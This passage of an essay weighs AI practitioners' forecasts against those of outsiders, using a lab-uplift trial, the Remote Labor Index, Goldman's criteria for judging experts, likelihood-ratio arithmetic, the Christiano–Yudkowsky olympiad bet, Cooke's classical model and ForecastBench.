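| Trial's planners | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The superforecasters came closest, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. The groups were small, and the differences between them aren't statistically significant. Still, the results show no sign that knowing the subject helped.

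The virologists may have misjudged beginners more than any other group did but come closest on how much AI would help. They thought 30% of beginners would succeed without AI, more than four times the actual rate, perhaps because people who have done these tasks for years forget how hard they are at first. But they expected AI to multiply the success rate by only about 1.3, less than the other groups expected. (Dividing one group median by another gives only a rough idea of what individuals thought.) When Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range of 0.7 to 2.6.

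The trial had only nine successes in all, too few to show that AI made no difference. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. People with AI did somewhat better at growing cells (69% succeeded, compared with 55%), and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Both groups said YouTube had helped them more than any other resource, including any single AI model.

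The survey didn't include machine learning practitioners as a separate group, so we can't tell how they would have done. They would have known more than most people about how good the models were, but predicting this result also required knowing how often a beginner contaminates a dish of cells or orders the wrong material.

Estimating danger from laboratory skill takes a further step. The forecasters gave a median 0.3% chance of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, and lowered it to 0.2% after seeing the results. They also considered a hypothetical future trial in which 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Given that fivefold gain, they put the risk at 0.7%, only about double their original estimate.

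### Freelance work and other fast changes

Real-world effects do not always lag as they did in these cases, so forecasters can also err by always expecting a delay. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), measures how often an AI agent's work on real freelance projects is at least as good as that of the professionals whom clients had paid to do them. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In April 2026, MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) still described AI as failing at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. If the April description was up to date, nearly all of the rise came within seven months.

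Freelance projects lack many of the obstacles in radiology. The client sends written instructions and files, gets files back and can usually judge the result. Licensing requirements and insurers' rules seldom apply. A forecaster who knew this would have expected AI to affect freelance work sooner than medicine, even without knowing how either kind of model worked.

The index measures what AI can do, not how many freelancers have lost work. A client who gave every project to Fable 5.2 would have to check all the results and find another way to finish nearly six in ten projects. Ordinary office work may also be harder than a self-contained project. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. In software, METR's *Notes* reports that project maintainers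 would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, though that was in March 2026, with older models.

Forecasters have also underestimated some economic effects, such as the growth of AI companies' revenue in 2025. Adding a few years to every practitioner's predicted date would have given the wrong answer about revenue, even though it would have worked for radiologists.

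### Nardo's argument about politics

Some forecasters think these non-technical questions will soon dominate. In *Forecasting alpha is running out* (December 2026), Nardo argues that people with good records on AI are losing their "alpha", an investor's word for an edge over the market. They did well by taking trends in AI capabilities seriously even when the results sounded like science fiction. Nardo argues that politics, geopolitics, the economy and culture will now do more to determine how AI turns out, and that these forecasters have a worse record on those subjects.

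Nardo's main example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, four years before he co-wrote *AI 2027*. It correctly predicted that text predictors would become chatbots and then agents that write notes to themselves. Its estimate for the size of the largest training run in 2024 was also close. But it predicted a much larger surge of AI propaganda than occurred, and a split of the internet into separate ideological camps that never happened. *AI 2027* likewise predicted that China would bring its AI labs together by mid-2026, yet DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete.

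This is thin evidence, since both scenarios involve the same forecaster, and some of the successes weren't very technical. One was the prediction that by 2023 AI would earn enough to pay for training runs costing over $100 million, which is a prediction about customers. *AI 2027* also forecast OpenAI's 2025 revenue much more accurately than it forecast scores on SWE-bench Verified. Economic trends can be as easy to extend as technical ones when regular figures are available. The misses were mostly about how governments and voters would react.

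Nardo adds that forecasts are becoming less precise, because the 2021 scenario described a single future, while *AI 2027* came with a wide range of dates. But leaving out the author's uncertainty doesn't make a story without probabilities more precise, and a wide range may be better calibrated.

A small survey gives Nardo's argument better support. Soon after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute questioned ten superforecasters and eight experts on AI forecasting, about half of whom had experience of machine learning research. The experts gave a median probability of 20% that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029, and the superforecasters gave 8%. When both groups imagined that AI had beaten human researchers on month-long projects, the medians rose to 20.5% and 18%, so this one piece of technical evidence would have settled most of the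 disagreement.

The experts and superforecasters disagreed about what would happen to society. They considered four extreme events, such as the world's energy use doubling or halving in a year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained when they assumed that AI progress had become three or ten times as fast. The survey can't show which group was right, and with 18 participants its results are only suggestive. But the superforecasters mostly cited physical limits and how people would intervene, and knowing more about AI models wouldn't resolve those questions.

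Technical forecasting hasn't become easy, though. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's figures for Anthropic had greatly surprised them. If the figures are right, AI is already speeding up AI research by as much as *AI 2027* had predicted for five months later. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given a 50% chance that before 2029 a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Now all of them think this will probably happen in 2027. They are some of the best-known forecasters of AI capabilities, and they had just moved their dates by a year or more over a purely technical question.

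Their new forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down very much, so a reader who wants an overall probability has to add a political forecast. Suppose the chance of such AI researchers by the end of 2027 is 80% without a slowdown and 20% with one. The overall probability is then 74% if a slowdown has a 10% chance, and 50% if it has a 50% chance. A practitioner can help estimate the 80% and perhaps the 20%, but has no special knowledge of whether governments will act. The same is true of one of Nardo's other questions, whether tensions over Taiwan will disrupt the chip supply. Someone who has trained large models can estimate how much a shortage would delay the next one, but needs a regional specialist to estimate how likely the shortage is.

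## How much weight to give the credential

A reader who splits a forecast into technical and non-technical parts knows whom to ask about each, but people with the right background still disagree. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) considers a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and doesn't know the subject well enough to tell who is right. The novice can still use five kinds of evidence: the arguments the experts give, whether other experts agree with them, how other experts rate them, what they stand to gain, and how often they have been right before.

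### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

An expert's argument usually mixes claims a novice can check with claims only another expert can. For example, the argument that AI agents will soon finish month-long software projects may rest on published test scores, which anyone can look up. It may also rest on the claim that a training method will keep working with ten times as much computation, which very few people can check.

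A novice can also check whether each side answers the other's points. If the practitioner answers all of the economist's points and the economist answers none of the practitioner's, Goldman counts that as some evidence that the practitioner knows more. He gives much less weight to how quick and smooth the answers are, since a well-coached witness can sound that way too. A written exchange is better evidence than a live debate because both people have time to think of a reply.

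Degrees and jobs reflect how other experts rated a person. When a leading lab hires someone to train models, other engineers thought the person could do that, but they probably didn't test the person's forecasts. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, describe a review of six panels whose members rated one another's expertise. Members with more years of experience and more publications got higher ratings, but the ratings didn't match how well people did on questions with known answers. None of this research was about AI, but it's a reason to be cautious when someone recommends a forecaster as widely respected in the field.

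An expert's interests are often the easiest thing to find out about. Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Some of that gap may come from which drugs each group chose to study. Goldman worries more about a bias that a whole field shares, such as a habit of overstating results to outsiders to win funding. Asking more people in the same field won't reveal such a bias.

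Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. His example is an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130. Today only someone with astronomical training can say whether it will happen, but on the day anyone there will be able to see whether it does. Similarly, few people in 2022 could judge whether a language model would soon reach a given score on a mathematics test, and now everyone can see that it did. A correct answer is also more convincing when there were many possible answers, because a lucky guess is less likely. A forecaster who correctly predicted a score between 70% and 75% deserves more credit than one who correctly predicted that scores would rise.

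Most practitioners have never published a forecast that anyone could score. Without one, a novice has to rely on weaker evidence, and the most tempting kind is a count of how many practitioners hold each view.

### Why agreement can count for little

Suppose a well-known researcher, Dana, makes a prediction. If the prediction is true, there was a 60% chance that Dana would make it, and if it's false, a 30% chance. The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable the evidence is if the prediction is true than if it's false. Here it is 60/30 = 2, so hearing Dana make the prediction should double the odds that it's right.

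If Emil agrees with Dana, the reader gets the ratio for both of them by multiplying Dana's ratio by the chance that Emil would agree if she were right, divided by the chance that he would agree if she were wrong.

| How Emil forms his view | Agrees if Dana is right | Agrees if Dana is wrong | Ratio for both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats whatever Dana says | 100% | 100% | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| Usually follows Dana without checking | 80% | 80% | 2 × 1 = 2 |
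| Checks Dana's reasons and sometimes finds a mistake | 80% | 40% | 2 × 2 = 4 |

If Emil doesn't check, his agreement adds nothing, and neither would the agreement of twenty more people like him. This example adds numbers to Goldman's proof. Emil's agreement can count even if he isn't wholly independent of Dana, as long as he is less likely to agree with her when she is wrong than when she is right. Goldman also concludes that a small group whose members check for themselves can outweigh a larger one whose members follow a few leaders.

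Many AI researchers rely on the same evidence, even if few of them copy each other blindly. Employees of one lab have seen the same internal results, and outside analysts have read the same published scores. A misleading score can mislead all of them at once. Their agreement offers some protection against errors of reasoning, because one of them might have noticed a bad inference from the score, but much less against errors in the score itself.

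A reader can ask each person what their view is based on and what would have changed their mind. Two researchers who got the same result from separate experiments provide much better evidence than fifty who read about one experiment.

### How a resolved forecast shifts trust

The same arithmetic shows how much a resolved forecast should shift a reader's trust between two people. The reader divides the probability the first person gave to what happened by the probability the second gave, then multiplies the result by the starting odds in favor of the first person.

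For example, suppose a reader trusts two forecasters equally. The first gave an 80% chance to something that then happened, and the second gave it 40%. The ratio of these probabilities is 2, so the odds go from 1:1 to 2:1, and the first forecaster's share of the reader's trust rises from 50% to 67%. If the event hadn't happened, the ratio would have been 20/60, and that share would have fallen to 25%.

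On the four AI questions in the 2022 tournament, domain experts gave the actual outcomes about 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters did. These ratios multiply to about 65, so a reader who began by trusting the groups equally would end up giving the experts 98% of their trust.

Multiplying the ratios from all four questions gives far too high a figure, because multiplying is only valid if each question provides new evidence. Suppose the groups' only real disagreement was whether language models would improve very quickly. The experts gave this a 25% chance and the superforecasters 10%, and everyone understood that all four results would follow if it happened. The correct ratio for all four questions together would then be 25/10 = 2.5, but someone who treated them as separate would calculate 2.5⁴, or 39.

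The real questions weren't linked quite that tightly, so the evidence is worth somewhat more than a single question. The typical ratio among the four (their geometric mean) is 2.8, so a combined ratio near 3 is much easier to defend than 65. A ratio of 3 would give the experts 75% of a reader's trust. Even that weight should apply only to forecasts of what AI can do, because the two groups were about equally accurate across all resolved questions.

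Colson and Cooke advise against using likelihood ratios as weights because they reward experts for exaggerating when the experts know that readers will use them to assign trust. Suppose a forecaster believes that something has a 60% chance, and their weight will be the probability they gave to the actual outcome. If they say 60%, their expected weight is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If they say 100%, it is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.60. Over many questions the exaggerator will be caught, because the probabilities are multiplied together and one wrong answer given with certainty reduces the product to zero. But a reader who has seen only three or four of their forecasts may not have seen a wrong one yet.

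### Christiano, Yudkowsky and the mathematical olympiad

A well-known pair of AI forecasts shows how little one question can prove. In November 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about how soon AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano had trained language models at OpenAI and helped develop the method of training them with human feedback. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had written about the dangers of AI for two decades but had not trained such models.

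*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, February 2022) sets out the terms of a bet on whether an AI built before the International Mathematical Olympiad could win gold under the contest's time limits in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave this an 8% chance. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%", which Christiano treated as exactly 16% after emailing him.

The two hadn't always used the same deadline. In a comment on a related prediction market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano recalled that Yudkowsky had once talked about AI having the capability by the end of 2025, which would have allowed five more months. Christiano added that his own probability had started below 4% and rose when he looked at real problems and medal cutoffs.

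In July 2025 OpenAI announced that one of its models had reached gold-medal standard on that year's problems. According to the company's statement, quoted in Simon Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, the model worked under the contestants' rules: two sessions of four and a half hours, no tools or internet access, and proofs written in ordinary language. The prediction market resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

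Yudkowsky gave the outcome twice the probability Christiano did, so the likelihood ratio is 2 in Yudkowsky's favour. If AI had failed, the ratio would have been 92/84, or 1.1, in Christiano's favour. Christiano worked this out in advance and promised Yudkowsky "1 bit of epistemic credit", meaning a factor of two, for a win.

Suppose a reader had given Christiano 60% of their trust because of his experience with models. A ratio of 2 would cut his share to 43%, less than the other forecaster's. A commenter on the post thought this change was far too large and suggested a ratio of about 1.05, which would leave Christiano with 59%. Christiano largely agreed. Each man had thought about the question for a few hours at most, so the result tested their quick guesses about one contest more than their wider views of AI. Christiano also pointed out that he had never worked on getting machines to prove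 theorems.

Another commenter had put the chance at 30% and, when asked why, could offer only an intuition. The same arithmetic gives this commenter a ratio of almost 4 over Christiano and nearly 2 over Yudkowsky. The method needs far more than one question, since here it ranks an unexplained intuition above both of their forecasts.

The result is even weaker evidence about practitioners in general, because the comparison had only one person on each side. One commenter believed most people working in deep learning would have given more than 16%. Christiano guessed most AI academics would have been on his side. If both were right, people with hands-on experience of deep learning would have done well on this question, and Christiano was an exception.

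### Combining two forecasts

A reader can average two forecasts instead of choosing between them, and one good way is to average their log-odds. Suppose a practitioner gives an event a 30% chance, an outsider gives it 10%, and the reader weights their forecasts 0.6 and 0.4. The combined forecast is about 20%.

The log-odds of 30% are ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.85, and those of 10% are ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.20. The weighted average is 0.6 × (−0.85) + 0.4 × (−2.20) = −1.39. Converting back gives odds of e^(−1.39) = 0.25, or one to four, which is a probability of 20%.

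An ordinary weighted average of the two percentages is 22%, so the method hardly matters here, but it matters a lot when one forecast is extreme. If the outsider had said 0.1% instead of 10%, the ordinary average would be 18% and the log-odds average about 4%. The log-odds average makes sense if the reader thinks that someone who says 0.1% has strong evidence for it. If the outsider is more likely to be careless with small numbers, the ordinary average is safer.

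Giving a credential a little more or less weight will often change the combined forecast by only a few percentage points. With equal weights, the forecasts of 30% and 10% combine to 18%, and with a weight of 0.75 on the practitioner's they combine to 23%. Finding out why the forecasts differ is usually more useful than arguing at length about the weights.

### Setting weights with test questions

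Roger Cooke developed a way to set experts' weights by testing them. Colson and Cooke call it the classical model, and engineers, volcanologists and public health researchers have used it. The experts answer the questions of interest and about ten others from their field whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each quantity, they give a middle estimate and a range that they think has a 90% chance of containing the true value.

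The organisers then ask how surprising the results would be if the expert's ranges were as reliable as claimed. If a perfectly calibrated expert answers ten questions, one value should fall outside its range on average. Three or more would fall outside 7% of the time, four or more 1%, and five or more 0.2%. The full calculation also uses the middle estimates, and the resulting probability is the expert's accuracy score. The organisers multiply it by a score for narrow ranges, since anyone can be right by saying that a percentage lies between 0 and 100. Experts whose accuracy score falls below a cutoff get no weight.

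In one study, nine specialists estimated how much damage invasive species had done in the Great Lakes of North America. They also answered thirteen test questions on such things as the weight of fish that commercial boats had landed in 2006, before the official figures came out. All nine had strong professional qualifications, but their accuracy scores ran from 0.45 down to a few billionths. Only two received any weight in the weighted combination, which scored 0.93 for accuracy, compared with 0.04 when all nine counted equally. The middle estimates of the damage were similar either way, but the equal-weight ranges were about a third wider.

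Colson and Cooke examined 33 such studies, with more than 300 experts. Only about a quarter of the experts scored above 0.05, a conventional threshold for statistical tests. For a fairer check of performance weighting, they set the weights using some of the test questions and evaluated them on the others. Performance weighting then beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies. Cooke is evaluating a method he invented, but other researchers can repeat the analysis because it uses recorded answers.

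Finding good test questions is the hard part. Colson and Cooke say general-knowledge questions don't work, because experts answer them no better than other people do and the results don't predict how well the experts will do in their own field. Good test questions are close to the question the experts are being asked to forecast, and forthcoming reports and unpublished data are good sources for them.

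For a forecast of next year's benchmark scores, suitable questions might include:

- the score of a newly released model on a test that an independent group has run but not yet published;
- the gap between that score and the one the model's developer announced;
- how much the score rises when the model gets eight tries instead of one;
- the score on problems that the developer has never seen.

A test for the forecast about month-long software projects should also include questions about how many AI-written changes a project's maintainers accepted and how often a person had to step in. The organisers should include measures on which AI might do worse than hoped, and leave out anything that a lab employee has already seen.

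Nobody can write a convincing test of skill at predicting when machines will do every task better than people, because there is no evidence that performance on any short-term question predicts that skill. The method may not work for forecasts about society either. Colson and Cooke cite the view that there may be no expertise in predicting outcomes that depend heavily on human behaviour.

### The dispute over deference

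Some people think readers should spend less time assessing forecasters and more time on the arguments. Yudkowsky has argued that once someone fully understands an argument, it replaces the authority of the person who made it. An expert's belief is useful because it suggests that good reasons exist. If the reader has those reasons and can judge them, the expert's belief adds almost nothing.

He gives the example of a sprinkler that runs at night and makes the pavement slippery. Knowing it is night gives you some reason to expect a slippery pavement, but once you know the sprinkler is on, the time no longer matters. In the same way, a good technical argument about rocks should be nearly as convincing from a teenager with a criminal record as from a famous geologist.

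Yudkowsky admits that authority never becomes completely irrelevant. An experienced person is more likely to know of evidence against the argument, and some steps may rest on intuitions that took thirty years to acquire. He also assumes that the reader knows enough to follow the argument, which is often in doubt.

Ben Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, replied in effect that people defer whether or not they should, so they should examine track records. Yudkowsky had recently written that humanity was almost certain to die because of AI. Garfinkel thought the piece had influenced many readers despite containing few new arguments. He pointed to Yudkowsky's earlier predictions, including one from his youth that nanotechnology would probably kill everyone, and saw a pattern of dramatic and overconfident forecasts.

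Garfinkel also argued that the first person to take an idea seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it's true. Pioneers have had longer to think about the idea, but they may be attached to it, and some were early only because they were overconfident.

Garfinkel later listed several faults in his own post. He had used the first examples that came to mind, and although he called them cherry-picked, he hadn't explained how he chose them. He also hadn't shown how to weigh the failures against Yudkowsky's achievements. Anyone who judges a forecaster by a list of famous mistakes has the same problem. A fair record includes every scorable forecast, or at least a selection made by a rule that ignores how the forecasts turned out.

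Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected in the discussion of Garfinkel's post that almost every original thinker has a mixed record, because people who never make large claims can't get them wrong. He thought the main reason to defer to someone like Yudkowsky is to learn which ideas deserve attention, not to adopt his probabilities. Garfinkel answered that an unusually innovative thinker doesn't necessarily give unusually reliable probabilities, and that it matters whether the risk is 5% or 99%.

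Each of them is right for the purpose he has in mind. People with original ideas are worth listening to when deciding what to study, even if they are often wrong, but Garfinkel's approach is more useful to a reader who needs a probability.

Ngo raised another problem that affects any score. Some forecasters give the estimate their own reasoning implies, while others first adjust it towards what their colleagues believe. The adjusted estimates will usually be better calibrated, but they contain less independent information. If everyone adjusts, each person defers to others who are also deferring, and Goldman's proof applies. It helps to ask forecasters for both estimates.

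The strongest objection to relying on arguments is that outsiders often can't check the technical premises. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) calls trying to settle an expert dispute for oneself extremely unpromising, since experts are by definition better trained. For example, researchers had to train more models to show that DeepMind had mostly misdiagnosed the error in OpenAI's scaling advice, although outsiders with statistical skill found the mistake in DeepMind's own formula.

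It makes sense to give the credential weight only for the premises that depend on it. Suppose the practitioner and the economist who disagree about month-long projects each split their forecast into two parts.

| | Practitioner | Economist | Practitioner's weight | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents can do the projects within two years | 80% | 50% | 0.75 | 74% |
| If they can, companies leave them unsupervised | 70% | 20% | 0.25 | 30% |
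| Both | 56% | 10% | | 22% |

A reader who gave the practitioner a weight of 0.75 for the whole forecast would get 41%, nearly twice as high. Much of the difference comes from relying on the practitioner's experience with models to answer a question about managers.

### Weights for the four types of forecast

The same approach works for all four types of forecast. The last column shows how good the evidence about practitioners is, not how confident they sound.

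| Type of forecast | What hands-on practice adds | What else to ask for | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental result | A good deal if the person has seen recent results from the same setting, and little if they have only a written summary | How much results vary between identical runs, and a small pilot experiment | Moderate: a few small studies of people, and larger ones of language models |
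| Benchmark score | A better sense of how a score came about, and sometimes access to unpublished results | The recent trend, the test conditions and a numerical range | Weak: AI experts beat superforecasters in 2022, but few of them may have been practitioners |
| Date of a broad milestone | Perhaps a better idea of which obstacles are real | Interim predictions that will resolve soon, and answers to differently worded questions | Very weak: nobody can score the dates yet |
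| Effect on the world | An estimate of what the technology will be able to do | Specialists in the work, its costs and its regulation | Moderate evidence that practice adds little: one trial and several cases |

When a practitioner and an equally thoughtful outsider disagree and there is no track record to go on, reasonable starting weights for the practitioner might be 0.8 for the next experiment in a project they work on, 0.6 for a benchmark score a year away and 0.5 for the date of a broad milestone. For an effect on an industry, 0.3 seems about right if the outsider knows that industry well. These are rough judgements, and ten scored forecasts from the people concerned would be a good reason to abandon them.

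The 0.6 figure for benchmarks is lower than the 0.75 you would get from the tournament's ratio of 3. I lowered it because that ratio came from a period of unusually fast progress, and perhaps few of the experts had trained models.

### Short-term records and long-term risks

A good record of forecasting the next year may be little evidence of skill at forecasting the next century. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the tournament's short-term questions and views on the risks by 2100, so a reader can't settle the argument about extinction by checking which side has better predicted test scores.

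This doesn't rule out a connection. The participants were so similar in accuracy that a modest link would have been hard to detect, and people who are good at predicting five or ten years ahead may differ more in their views.

An event can still be useful evidence about long-run AI progress even when it is weak evidence about whom to trust. Before the olympiad result, Christiano wrote that an AI gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, which would double the odds from 1:3 to 2:3. He expected the event to change his own forecast much more than it should change other people's opinion of him.

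### AI systems as forecasters

Readers can now consult AI systems as well as human experts. ForecastBench compares the predictions of AI systems with those of superforecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for up-to-date information and combines forecasts from several models.

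ForecastBench generates some questions automatically from regularly published data, such as share prices and economic statistics, and takes others from prediction markets, often about one-off events. The data questions suit a machine that can look up a lot of figures quickly. Cassi's system ranked slightly above the superforecasters on the market questions as well, which no AI had done before.

The comparison has weaknesses. The Forecasting Research Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. It had planned a new round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment, which has an interest in the outcome because it sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that an AI that follows the markets will change its forecasts whenever they move. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, markets swung towards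 expecting American interest rates to stop rising. According to Good Judgment, superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and were right.

A separate analysis, *The copier line*, gives this objection some support. Of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, 442 did worse than the market price available to them, and none demonstrably beat it. An AI that stays close to the price can therefore look as good as a superforecaster without knowing much about the subject. But many useful questions about AI progress, such as whether an experiment will work, have no market price to copy.

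AI systems now compete with practitioners at running experiments. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, the best model needed less than half as much computing as the best human expert to reach the same result. An outsider can ask such a system to look for errors in a practitioner's technical argument, which weakens the claim that only people who have trained models can check the premises. But if the practitioner, the economist and the reader all consult the same model, all three will be exposed to the same errors, so their agreement will be little more evidence than the model's answer alone.
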